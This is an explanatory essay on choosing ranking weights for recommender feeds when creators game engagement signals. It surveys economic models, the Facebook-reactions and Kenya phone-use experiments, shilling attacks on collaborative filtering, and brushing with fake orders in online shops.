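Suppose two signals each have a noise variance and a value-faithfulness of 1, and differ only in that one is easy to game ($A = 1$) and the other is four times as hard to game ($A = 4$).

With equal weights, the better item leads by $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ before noise. Each score has a noise variance of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, so the difference between the two scores has a variance of 1. The better item therefore ranks first with probability 0.84, the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below 1. The height of the curve at 1 is 0.242. Each creator puts $0.242 \times 0.5 = 0.121$ units of effort into the cheap signal and a quarter as much, 0.030, into the robust one. The cost is $\tfrac12(0.121^2 + 4 \times 0.030^2)$, or about 0.009. Other weights give these results:

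| Weight on cheap signal | Weight on robust signal | Effort on cheap signal | Effort on robust signal | Gaming cost per creator | Chance that the better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.220 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.0060 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.0091 | 0.84 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.0055 | 0.79 |

Combining the signals improves selection because their errors partly average out. Equal weights do this best, and they are the user's ideal weights here. The improvement from 0.76 to 0.84 would be just as large if gaming were impossible.

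Equal weights greatly reduce gaming compared with using the easily faked signal alone, but creators still spend about 50% more on gaming than they would if the platform used only the robust signal. Four-fifths of their spending under equal weights goes into the easily faked signal, which they had no reason to game until the platform gave it weight. Adding an easily faked signal to a robust one can therefore produce both a better ranking and more gaming.

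Giving the easily gamed signal a small weight can still reduce total gaming. The effort creators spend gaming it depends on the square of its weight, so a weight of 0.15 attracts very little effort, and lowering the robust signal's weight from 1 to 0.85 reduces gaming by more than that. Total gaming is lowest at weights of about 0.15 and 0.85, where creators waste 8% less effort than under the robust signal alone and the better item ranks first more often. The easily gamed signal's weight can rise to about 0.28 before gaming exceeds its level under the robust signal alone. At 0.28, the better item ranks first 82% of the time. Above that weight, any further improvement in selection comes with more gaming than the robust signal alone would cause.

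The conflict is sharper when the robust signal is also hard to predict. If the robust signal's noise variance is 3 instead of 1, the user's ideal weights become 0.75 on the easily gamed signal and 0.25 on the robust one. The better item then ranks first 79% of the time, compared with 66% under the robust signal alone, but each creator wastes more than five times as much. Platforms may well face this choice, because models have more data on common behaviours than on rare ones. Milli and colleagues note that Netflix came to rely more on viewing and less on ratings because viewing data were more plentiful.

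All these costs look small next to the prize, which is worth 1, but their size depends on the values chosen for $A$. If both signals were five times easier to game, every cost in the table would be five times as high and the chances in the last column would stay the same.

### The test on Facebook links

The Facebook experiment in *Choosing the Right Weights* applied the user's ideal weights to links from a data set of about 70 million. The data set breaks down each link's views and reactions by viewers' age, gender and political leaning. Facebook had added random noise to protect privacy, which left some links with more likes than views and others with negative counts. The researchers used a regression method designed for noisy measurements to estimate how likely a viewer was to have each type of reaction to each link.

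Users could react in six ways: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. The researchers had no survey of what users valued, so they treated a love as one unit of value and gave every other reaction a value equal to its correlation with love. They measured the noise in each prediction by repeating the estimate on 100 resamples of the data.

They then compared three sets of weights. Following the theory, the user-optimal weights were each reaction's value-faithfulness divided by its noise variance. One baseline used only value-faithfulness. The other used the relative weights that Facebook reportedly applied until 2018, in which a like counted for one point and each other reaction for five.

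The researchers refitted the first two sets of weights each month during 2017 and used them to rank the following month's links. They ranked only links with at least 100,000 views that month, which accounted for 90% of all link views.

The top links in the user-optimal ranking had more total user value than the top links in either baseline. The comparison with the first baseline is more informative because its weights, which equaled value-faithfulness, would have been unbeatable if the predictions had contained no noise. Allowing for noise shifted weight away from likes, leaving loves and wows with the most. The user-optimal ranking also did better on two measures that were not used to choose the weights. It contained less misinformation, according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and its links came from higher-quality domains, according to a combined set of expert ratings.

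The result for user value needs some caution. The weights came from the previous month, but the predicted chances of each reaction came from the same month as the outcomes, so they relied on information a live feed wouldn't have yet. Total value also depends on how many people saw a link, so it partly reflects how widely Facebook had already shown it.

More importantly, publishers never faced the new weights, so the test didn't show how they would adapt. If Facebook had adopted the user-optimal weights, publishers would have had good reason to write headlines that make people react with "wow". The data can't show how easy such headlines are to write or whether readers would be worse off. The experiment also didn't test the theory's prediction that publishers' efforts would cancel out.

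Milli and colleagues suggest watching domain quality as an indirect measure, since weights that favour poor domains would probably encourage poor articles. That is reasonable, but it still measures which existing links the weights pick. A direct test would apply new weights to only some creators. They explain that this is difficult because creators in the two groups compete for the same places, so a change for one group also affects the other, and because the experiment can interfere with tests the platform is running on users.

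### When effort changes the item

The model assumes that gaming leaves an item's value alone. Often it doesn't, as when a creator stretches the opening of a video and wastes everyone's time. In the worked example, suppose the better item is worth one unit more than the other, and each unit of effort on the cheap signal removes $h$ units of value from the item. Both creators game equally, so the user suffers the loss whichever item ranks first. Measured from the value of the worse item without gaming, the user can expect:

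$$\text{equal weights: } 0.841 - 0.121h \qquad\qquad \text{0.15 and 0.85: } 0.794 - 0.035h$$

If $h$ is above about 0.55, users are better off with the weights that minimise gaming. Any smaller harm still justifies moving some weight to the robust signal, because near equal weights a small shift has almost no effect on which item ranks first but reduces gaming of the more easily gamed signal roughly in proportion to its size.

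Effort can also make an item better, and Milli and colleagues say that their result for users would not hold in that case. If two creators made equal efforts, the order would still not change, but the user would have two better items to choose from. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) models contests in which creators put effort into quality and the platform decides how strongly to favour the best item. One rule always shows the best item, while another picks at random from all but the worst. The platform has to consider both how much quality creators will produce under each rule and how well the rule sorts existing items.

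A platform may show some viewers content that suits them less well in order to get better work from creators. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, the best policy shows the most able creators' work to viewers outside their category. This extra attention acts as a subsidy, and it grows with ability up to a limit because a more able creator's effort is worth more.

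*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) describes a case where the best policy for users changes when creators adapt. The platform estimates each user's tastes from noisy ratings and decides how strongly to regularise, or pull its estimates towards zero so that they don't follow the noise. Simulated creators then change their content to fit the estimates. If the catalogue is fixed, a distorted estimate only affects the choice among existing items, but creators who adapt build the distortion into new ones. The best policy therefore uses less regularisation when creators adapt, at least for users who prefer popular content. Experiments with film ratings and Amazon reviews, also using simulated creators, gave consistent results.

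None of these creators is gaming, and the result that gaming doesn't affect users applies only to effort that doesn't change the item's quality.

### When signals draw on the same time

Effort substitution implies that an hour spent on titles often makes it harder to find an hour for soliciting comments, but the cost formula treats the signals as independent. Adding the product $e_1e_2$ to the cost in the worked example would represent this substitution, because effort on either signal would then raise the marginal cost of effort on the other.

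With equal weights, creators then stop gaming the robust signal but still put 0.121 units into the easier one to fake, the same amount as before. The total cost falls from 0.0091 to 0.0073, which is still higher than the 0.0060 under the robust signal alone. Limited time reduces total gaming here but concentrates what remains on the signal that is easiest to fake. The opposite happens when a single tactic raises both signals, because gaming the second one then takes creators little extra effort.

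Two creators with the same cost function choose the same efforts however the signals interact, so their efforts still cancel when the signals share costs. The assumption of independence therefore affects how much effort they waste, but not who ranks first.

### More creators, and unequal ones

Far more than two creators compete for a place in a feed, and theory suggests that as their number grows, each may game less while total gaming increases. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) gives a formula for contests in which a player's chance of winning is proportional to effort. With $m$ identical players and the other terms set to 1, each player's effort is $\sqrt{m-1}/m$. Going from two players to ten lowers each player's effort from 0.5 to 0.3 but raises total effort from 1 to 3.

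Effort also depends on the share of entrants who win. In *Success functions in large contests* (2024), effort is highest when half of the entrants win, provided the noise is symmetric and large errors are rarer than small ones. A model in which two creators compete for one top spot has that same win rate, but X shows only 35 posts out of a few thousand candidates. For a prize of the same size, the two-creator model therefore probably overstates how hard each creator tries.

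*Choosing the Right Weights* includes a simulation with more than two items, though without gaming. It measured how often a randomly chosen item that the user valued ranked above one that the user did not. The theory's weights were close to the best ones when all the valued items attracted clicks and recommendations at the same average rates, but clearly different when those rates varied from item to item.

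Creators also differ from one another, and the model allows for differences in the value of their items, which discourage gaming. If both signals in the worked example had a value-faithfulness of 2 instead of 1, each creator's gaming cost at equal weights would fall by a factor of about 20, because the worse item would have little chance of catching up. But people may not respond to uneven contests this way. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) reports that standard theory predicts both contestants will reduce their effort as the gap in ability widens, but that stronger contestants did not behave as predicted. They may have failed to anticipate that weaker rivals would give up.

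A difference in gaming ability is a more serious problem for the model, because the creators' efforts cancel out only if gaming is equally hard for both. If gaming is easier for the creator of the worse item, that item's score rises relative to the better one's, and the choice of weights affects which item ranks first.

Efforts can fail to cancel even between creators who find gaming equally easy, if it is easy enough. Suppose the platform ranks only on the more easily gamed signal, and gaming it becomes ten times easier, with $A = 0.1$. Under the formula, both creators then spend 0.241. The creator of the worse item would be spending that for a 24% chance of a prize worth 1, and would do slightly better by not gaming at all. Once that creator stops, the other has no reason to keep spending as much, so the formula no longer describes an equilibrium. The paper's proof does not account for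 this case because it applies a condition to the worse item's creator that is guaranteed only for the better item's creator.

The same problem affects the claim that gaming disappears when noise is very low. Only a big boost helps in that case, but it can still be worthwhile. In the original example, the creator of the worse item could overcome the whole gap on the easily faked signal for a little over 0.5 and be almost certain of winning 1. The result that gaming leaves the order unchanged is therefore least reliable when signals are precise and easy to fake.

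## Setting weights by how costly each signal is to fake

Gaming left the order of items unchanged in the two-creator ranking model because gaming was equally hard for both creators. When some creators find gaming easier than others, a high score may reflect either good work or skill at gaming. A platform then has to consider how easy each signal is to fake, even if its only goal is to show users the best items.

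### Natural behaviour and gaming ability

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes people by two traits. A person's natural action is what they would do if nobody judged them by it, and their gaming ability is how easily they can raise their action above that level. An observer sees only the action they take, which depends on both traits. As the reward for a high action grows, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

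Suppose one creator's videos would naturally hold viewers for 40 seconds and another's for 30. Once watch time affects ranking, the first creator adds 3 seconds of padding and the second, who is better at padding, adds 15. The second creator's videos now lead by 45 seconds to 43, even though they are worse. If the platform halves the reward for watch time and both creators halve their padding, the better videos lead again, by 41.5 seconds to 37.5.

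The paper also finds that when more observers can see people's actions, those actions can become less informative to the existing observers. If advertisers also started choosing creators by watch time, creators would have more reason to inflate it, and it could become a worse signal for the feed.

### Committing to a smaller weight

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), a designer sees one measure $x$ of each person and gives them an allocation $y$, such as a search ranking or a loan. The designer wants $y$ to match the natural action $\eta$, which for a website might be its true relevance to a query. The rule and the response to it are

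$$y = \beta x + \beta_0, \qquad x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the measure, $\gamma$ is the person's gaming ability, and $m$ is how easy the measure is for everyone to manipulate. Gaming that is the same for everyone does no harm to accuracy, since the designer can subtract it through $\beta_0$. Differences in $\gamma$ do the damage, and they matter more as $\beta$ grows.

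The designer's average squared error has two parts. Information loss is the error that remains even if the designer makes the best possible use of $x$. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using $x$ in some other way. The paper works through a case where $m$ and both variances equal 1 and the two traits are unrelated. Its formulas give these losses:

| Weight on the measure | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
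|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the measure) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (re-estimate until stable) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (assume nobody will game) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A designer who estimates the weight from data collected before anyone had a reason to game chooses 1. Once people respond to that weight, using the measure is no better than ignoring it. Repeatedly re-estimating on fresh data can bring the weight to 0.68, which is the best weight for the amount of gaming it causes. A weight of 0.59 is better still because it reduces the gaming. At the level of gaming that 0.68 causes, that weight minimizes the misallocation loss, so lowering it slightly adds almost nothing to the loss, while even a small reduction in gaming makes the measure more informative.

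The designer has to commit to the lower weight of 0.59. People game the measure less at that weight, which makes it more reliable, so a regression on the new data would give a weight of 0.74. A platform that automatically retrains its ranker on recent behaviour would probably adopt the higher weight and bring the gaming back.

Competition makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik expect a college with many rivals to make full use of test scores, because underusing them would hurt its own admissions without much changing how applicants prepare. A small video app is in a similar position if its creators make the same clips for larger rivals.

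The best weight can sometimes be above 1. Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. If the best gamers tend to have the worst products and ratings are fairly hard to manipulate, gaming narrows the gap between good and bad sellers' ratings, and a weight above 1 can widen it again. The advice to go below the stable weight can also reverse if the designer values gaming ability itself. With $m = 1$ and unrelated traits, this happens when gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to match. This might apply to a feed if viewers enjoy some of the skill used to hold their attention.

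If a feed ranks on a single signal, lowering that signal's weight does nothing by itself, because the order stays the same. The platform would have to make audience size depend less on rank, or add other signals and shift weight to them.

### Underweighting some signals and overweighting others

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) extends the problem to several features. An intermediary combines them into a score, which a receiver uses to make a decision. The person being scored wants a high decision and can distort each feature, but only they know how hard each one is for them to distort. The most accurate scoring rule underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others to keep the score right on average.

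The overweighting is necessary because the receiver acts in their own interest once they have the score. If the intermediary shrank every weight, the receiver would know that scores ran low and scale them back up. Ball also shows that the receiver is better off with only the score than with all the features. A receiver who saw every feature would be tempted to give the easily faked ones their full weight after all, and people would anticipate this. A platform could likewise give its ranking model a combined quality score instead of the raw counts, so that retraining couldn't restore the weight on one easily faked count.

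Adding a signal may help a platform tell good creators from good gamers, but some confusion remains unless some weighted combination of their gaming abilities is the same for everyone. In an online appendix, Ball proves that without such a combination, no equilibrium is fully informative.

### Measuring the cost of faking phone use

These models assume that the designer knows how costly each signal is to fake. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) measured those costs in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. The researchers built an app that recorded how people used their phones, much like the apps that lenders there use to decide who gets a loan. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so their app instead predicted monthly income, score on an intelligence test, and an index of overall phone activity.

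In some weeks, participants received no incentive, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. The researchers also held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour. They discussed such methods with participants when they joined, so that the estimates would account for some of what people might otherwise learn later.

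The model assumes that costs are quadratic. Changing behaviour $k$ by $d$ units costs person $i$

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{c_k}{\gamma_i}\,d^2$$

where $c_k$ is how costly the behaviour is to change and $\gamma_i$ is the person's gaming ability. Someone who earns $\beta$ per unit stops when the next unit would cost as much as it pays, at $d = \gamma_i\beta/c_k$. The researchers could therefore work out $c_k$ from how strongly people responded to payment.

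The estimated cost was 0.035 cents per squared unit for sending a text and 0.591 for making a call. For someone with a gaming ability of 1, a payment of one cent per action should therefore produce about 29 extra texts a week but fewer than two extra calls. Incoming messages and calls were harder to change than outgoing ones. Gaming was also 2.5 times easier for someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability than for someone at the 10th. The researchers tried to estimate how paying for one behaviour affected others, but set these effects to zero because the estimates were too noisy.

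They then chose weights that would predict well after people had responded to them:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \beta\cdot\big(x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct payment for person $i$, $x_i$ is their natural behaviour, and $C_i^{-1}\beta$ is the predicted change once the rule takes effect. Ordinary regression leaves out that last term. For comparison, the researchers used LASSO, a standard form of regression that shrinks weights and drops weaker predictors. They limited both rules to three behaviours so that participants could understand them. The rules for income were:

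| Behaviour | Cost of changing it | Standard rule (cents per action) | Adjusted rule (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to change.

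### Paying people to fool the app

In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Each participant faced either the standard or the adjusted rule, chosen at random. Some learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others saw the weights and had a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour.

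The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error), where the average payout was about $3.

| | Income, standard rule | Income, adjusted rule | All three outcomes, standard rule | All three outcomes, adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Incentive, weights secret | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Incentive, weights disclosed | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

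When the weights were disclosed, the adjusted rule's error was 13% lower across all three outcomes and 5% lower for income. When they were secret, its error was 5% lower across all outcomes and almost identical for income. People who didn't know the income rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded. Those who saw the rule shifted, on average, toward the behavior it rewarded, although none of these changes was large enough to distinguish from zero.

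Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. The paper reports an increase of about 8% with the adjusted rule, but this is relative to the standard rule's error when secret. Relative to its own error when secret, the adjusted rule's error rose by 13%, from 3.80 to 4.31. A revision, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports increases of 23% for the standard rule and 9.3% for the adjusted one, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

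The pooled results support the adjusted rule, but the income result is weak on its own. Each disclosed version of the income rule covered fewer than 100 participant-weeks. The standard rule's error was 31 cents lower when people had a secret rule to game than when they had no incentive, which is hard to explain except by chance or differences between the groups. That gap is larger than the adjusted rule's 21-cent advantage under disclosure. Phone use also predicted income poorly, explaining less than 2% of the variation among people the model hadn't seen, compared with 62% for phone activity.

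### Adjusting in advance or retraining afterwards

Many companies deal with gaming by keeping their rules secret and retraining them as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues compared retraining with their own method in a simulation. They chose the simulation to show how badly standard approaches can fail. One of its three signals was highly predictive but easy to fake, and some people were ten times better at gaming than others.

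An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before anyone gamed it and almost 4,000 afterwards. Retraining on all the data so far reduced the error to 626 after one round and 4.4 after three, but took about a thousand rounds to reach 1.96. The adjusted rule reached 1.94 immediately. When retrained on only the latest round, the regression never settled and kept switching between high and low weights on the easily faked signal.

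The adjusted rule also did well when its cost estimates were wrong. When the researchers doubled the estimated costs and ignored the links between signals, its error was 10.8, still far below that of the ordinary regression. But it performed poorly when nobody gamed the signals, with an error of 9.2 against 0.27 for the ordinary regression. A platform that greatly overestimates gaming would therefore needlessly give up useful information.

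### How phones differ from feeds

The app paid each person based on their own behaviour, regardless of what others did. In a feed, a creator's reward depends on outranking other creators, so the value of an extra like changes as those rivals adapt. Participants could also send more texts whenever they wanted, but creators have to get other people to click or reply, and those people may tire of a trick.

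Sending texts didn't make anyone richer, so the researchers could count every response to payment as gaming. A platform can't treat every increase in watch time that way, because the creator may have made either a better video or a slower one. The researchers could also check their predictions against survey answers and test results, whereas a platform has no direct record of an item's value.

Participants in the Kenya experiment also had only a week to earn a few dollars, while professional creators can spend years refining a tactic and teaching it to others. The experiment may therefore overstate how hard signals are to fake, and the gap between skilled and unskilled gamers is probably wider on a large platform.

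### Estimating gaming costs on a platform

No platform appears to have published estimates of how costly each signal is for creators to fake. As of October 2025, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no other work in any setting that had tested an adjusted rule against real manipulation.

A platform could randomly assign creators to receive a bonus for replies, a bonus for watch time, or no bonus. The change in each signal per dollar of bonus would show how easily creators can raise it. To separate gaming from improvement, the platform would also need to ask viewers whether the videos had got better. If a signal rises but viewers' ratings don't, it is a good candidate for a lower weight.

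Evidence from past weight changes is easier to get but harder to interpret. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) shows how to estimate costs where a rule is already in force and people may already be gaming it, but the method requires random variation in the weight on each behaviour. When a platform changes several weights for everyone on the same day, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of each weight from one another or from those of news, holidays and other changes to the app. Introducing the weights to different language communities in a random order would give better evidence, provided creators knew about the change or had time to discover it.

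Asking people is easier still. In the original study, 177 people, including researchers and online workers, predicted how Kenyans would respond to payments. They underestimated the costs, but their estimates correlated at 0.75 with the measured costs, so they were fairly good at judging which behaviours were easier to fake. Björkegren and colleagues later built rules from people's answers to hypothetical questions. According to their model, these rules would give about four-fifths of the benefit of measured costs when predicting income under disclosure, but no benefit when predicting intelligence. They did not test these rules on participants.

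Language models might provide another rough estimate. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 how people should divide their effort to raise a score. In most settings, following the advice raised scores about as much as following the standard theoretical model. But this doesn't show that the advice matches what real people do, and none of the scores came from a recommender.

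Competition between creators complicates any experiment of this kind. Suppose a platform raises the weight on replies for 1% of creators, and each of them gains 10 points by asking for comments. The score needed to get into a feed barely moves, so they reach a much larger audience. If the platform raised the weight for everyone and all creators gained 10 points, the required score would also rise by 10 points and nobody would reach a larger audience. The small trial overstates how much creators would gain from the tactic if everyone used it, and may overstate how many would keep using it.

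The comparison group changes as well. Its members lose places in the ranking to the creators in the trial and may start asking for replies to catch up, or copying what they see doing well. The difference between the groups then shrinks, and replies look harder to game than they are. With cash bonuses, both groups can keep the same ranking formula, but any extra replies still raise the scores of the creators who get them.

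Randomising whole communities that rarely compete with each other, such as speakers of different languages, would remove much of this interference. But the platform would then be comparing dozens of communities instead of millions of creators, so the estimates would be much less precise, especially for signals that respond only slightly to a change in weight.

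## When one tactic raises several signals at once

Adding signals to a score gives little protection if one tactic raises them all. A creator who rewrites a calm post to make readers angry may get more clicks, replies and shares from that one change. Someone who runs a fake account can have it open a video, watch to the end, like it and comment, and once the account exists, each additional action takes very little extra effort. A platform will miss these tactics if it only measures how hard each signal is to fake on its own.

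X's August weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 5 for a reply. Suppose angrier wording in an invented post raises the predicted chance of a reply from 1% to 2%, of a repost from 0.5% to 1%, and of a like from 3% to 4%. The score rises by 0.05 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.06, so one edit gains points on three signals. A signal on which the edit loses points would do more to resist this tactic. X weights reports at −234, so raising the chance of a report from 0.004% to 0.03% would cancel the whole gain.

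### Two signals and a single trick

The two-creator model in *Choosing the Right Weights* assumes that creators game each signal with a separate kind of effort. The calculation below allows one tactic to raise several signals. It is an illustration, not a published result.

Let one trick raise both signals by $t$, at a cost of $t^2/2$. The trick raises the weighted sum by $(w_1+w_2)\,t$, so creators stop where

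$$t = f(w\cdot VF)\,(w_1+w_2)$$

If a tactic raises every signal by one point per unit of effort and the weights add up to 1, each unit of effort raises the score by one point, however the platform divides the weights. Equal weights therefore don't dilute the tactic's effect, although splitting the weight does reduce waste when each signal needs a separate tactic.

The table assumes that every signal has a noise variance of 1 and a value-faithfulness of 1, that noise is independent across signals, and that the platform weights the signals equally. It also assumes that each separate trick costs as much per unit as the shared one.

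| Signals in the score | Chance that the better item ranks first | Gaming cost per creator, separate tricks | Gaming cost per creator, one shared trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

Going from one signal to two cuts the waste by about 40% if each signal needs its own trick, but raises it by about a fifth if one trick works on both. The increase happens because averaging two signals makes the scores less noisy, which raises the height of the bell curve at the better item's lead from 0.220 to 0.242. A small boost is then more likely to change the order, so both creators put more into boosting their scores.

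With ten signals, there is so little noise that the better item is almost certain to stay ahead, so gaming brings little benefit. Extra signals can therefore reduce even gaming that raises several signals at once, but only by making the ranking much more accurate.

That benefit depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful for signals that respond to the same things. A model that overestimates someone's interest in gardening will probably overpredict their clicks, likes and watch time on gardening videos. If the errors in two signals have a correlation of 0.5, the better item ranks first 79% of the time and the shared trick wastes 0.027. If the errors are identical, both figures are the same as with one signal.

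Signals can also rise together because a video is good. Good videos tend to get both more likes and more watch time, and the model accounts for this by including an item's value in every prediction. To find out whether a tactic links two signals, a platform would have to measure how both change when creators adopt it, for instance when they start withholding the answer from their titles.

A second signal helps most when the trick lowers it. Suppose each unit of effort raises the first signal by 1 and lowers the second by 0.5, perhaps because the second predicts whether viewers will later say the video was worth their time. With equal weights, a unit of effort now adds only 0.25 to the score, and the waste falls from 0.029 to about 0.002. A different trick might still raise both signals.

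### Fake profiles and several ratings

Attackers can also try to change what a recommender learns. In a poisoning attack, they add fake users to its training data so that it shows certain items more or less often. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes how these attacks developed. Early attackers used simple recipes, such as having each fake user interact with the target item and either a random selection of other items or some very popular ones. Later attackers treated the design of the fake users as an optimisation problem.

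Some sites ask for several ratings of the same item. A hotel guest might rate cleanliness, breakfast and staff separately, which shows why the guest liked the place. Turk and Bilge (2019), in *Robustness analysis of multi-criteria collaborative filtering algorithms against shilling attacks*, adapted well-known fake-profile attacks to such systems and added one of their own. They tested the attacks on standard algorithms that find users with similar tastes, using several ways of combining similarity across the criteria, and concluded that these systems are highly vulnerable to manipulation. Asking for more ratings doesn't force an attacker to create more accounts, because one fake account can rate every criterion.

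*Multi-criteria group shilling attacks* (Turkoglu Kaya, Tindall and Meng, 2025) compared attacks on an overall rating with attacks on the separate criteria. The experiment used ratings from Yahoo! Movies, where people scored films on acting, story, direction and visuals as well as overall. One data set had 429 users and 491 films, the other 1,827 users and 1,471 films. The recommender sorted users into groups with similar tastes and made a list for each group.

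The researchers added fake users equal to 10% of the real ones (43 and 183 profiles). Each fake user gave the top rating to unpopular target films and ordinary ratings to "filler" films, to look like a real person. No filler film appeared in more than two fake profiles, which made the fake users look less alike. The less demanding version of the attack required knowing only the average rating across the whole site, while the other used each film's own average.

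To test the attack on lists of ten, the researchers mixed ten target films with 100 others and measured what share of the recommended ten were targets. Averaging their 24 configurations for each data set and filler size gives these shares:

| Data set | Filler films per fake profile | Attack on overall rating | Attack on separate criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 429 users | 1% of catalogue | 5.6% | 6.9% |
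| 429 users | 5% of catalogue | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| 1,827 users | 1% of catalogue | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| 1,827 users | 5% of catalogue | 7.3% | 8.9% |

The separate criteria were more vulnerable than the overall rating in three of the four comparisons, and about equally vulnerable in the other. The highest share in any configuration, 19%, also came from an attack on the separate criteria. For the larger data set, Turkoglu Kaya and colleagues call the overall rating more vulnerable, judging by how high the targets appear in the list, but most of their figures suggest the opposite.

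Picking ten films at random from the 110 would fill 9.1% of the list with targets on average, which is close to or above all eight average shares. Films that few people had rated or liked would presumably appear less often than that without the fake profiles, so the profiles probably had some effect. But the tables of shares include no results from before the attack, so they don't show how large the effect was.

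The researchers also attacked each criterion in turn and averaged the results, so the comparison doesn't show whether a film needs more fake support when the recommender adds the criteria into one score. The 10% attack is also large, since it would take ten million fake accounts on a site with 100 million users.

A closer test for a social media feed would use fake accounts to poison the training data of a model that predicts clicks, watch time and likes together, then repeat the attack with the same number of accounts on a model that predicts only clicks. The accounts attacking the first model would need to click, watch and like, and the experiment could record how much this added to the attackers' costs.

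### Fake orders in online shops

In online shops, a single fake order can easily produce a full set of signals. In brushing, a merchant pays people to order its products. Jin, Yang and Hosanagar describe in *To Brush or Not to Brush* how this usually works. The merchant sends money to the fake buyers, who place the orders and receive empty parcels or worthless goods. They then write good reviews, and the product moves up the search results. An Alibaba vice president estimated that 1.2 million merchants on the company's Taobao marketplace, about 17% of the total, faked 500 million transactions in 2013.

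Merchants also ask paid shoppers to arrive through a search engine instead of a direct link, and to chat briefly with a sales agent, according to Digital Commerce 360. One fake order can therefore produce a search click, a page view, a conversation, a sale, a delivery record and a five-star review. If a platform added any of these signals to a sales-based ranking, fake buyers would already be supplying it.

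Bought reviews have a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Study examines the impact of fake online reviews on sales* (2022) describes research on sellers who buy reviews through social media and end up with both many reviews and a high average rating. A shop that ranks on both numbers is partly counting the same bought reviews twice.

New products are easier to manipulate, since ten fake orders barely change the record of a product with 10,000 real ones. Digital Commerce 360 quotes a researcher, Xu, who found that half of the merchants creating fake orders had opened their stores less than 18 months earlier, and that merchants with fake sales achieved a higher rating ten times faster than others. The ranking then adds to this early advantage. *The Brushing Game in Online Marketplaces* (Liu, Jiang and Wu, 2023) models a platform that ranks retailers by sales and charges a commission on each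 sale. In the model, the retailer in the more prominent position earns more and has an advantage when the platform next assigns positions.

### How the weight on sales changes the incentive

Jin, Yang and Hosanagar use a model with two sellers, one of whom has the more popular product. Two customers arrive one after the other. Each can inspect the top-ranked product without effort, but inspecting the lower one takes some effort. The platform scores each product by adding weighted sales to its own noisy information about popularity, such as offline reputation, which fake orders can't change. Before the first customer arrives, each seller decides whether to place one fake order.

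If customers can inspect the lower-ranked product with very little effort, they find what they want wherever it ranks, and neither seller fakes orders. Otherwise, both sellers fake orders when doing so is cheap, and neither does when it is expensive. At costs in between, each seller chooses at random whether to fake an order, and raising the cost makes the popular seller fake less often but the less popular seller fake more often.

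The reason is that the popular seller starts ahead. Suppose that a fake order by that seller alone shifts 0.2 expected sales to them, whereas a fake order by the rival alone shifts 0.6 the other way. A real sale earns 1. These invented numbers give the following chances of faking:

| Cost of a fake order | Popular seller fakes | Less popular seller fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 25% |
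| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% |

When fake orders cost 0.3, the less popular seller expects the favourite to fake orders too, so it mostly gives up. At 0.5, the favourite rarely fakes orders, which leaves the less popular seller an opening worth 0.6. Stricter enforcement that raised the cost from 0.3 to 0.5 would therefore help the worse product reach the top. In part of this range, the paper finds that customers are worse off than if the platform had ignored sales. Enforcement helps again once it makes fake orders too expensive for either seller.

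This result is more a warning than a forecast. It requires each seller to randomise between faking and not faking at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent, and real merchants may not do this. It also assumes that a fake order costs both sellers the same. If the less popular seller has weaker finances or faces closer inspection, stricter enforcement might discourage that seller first.

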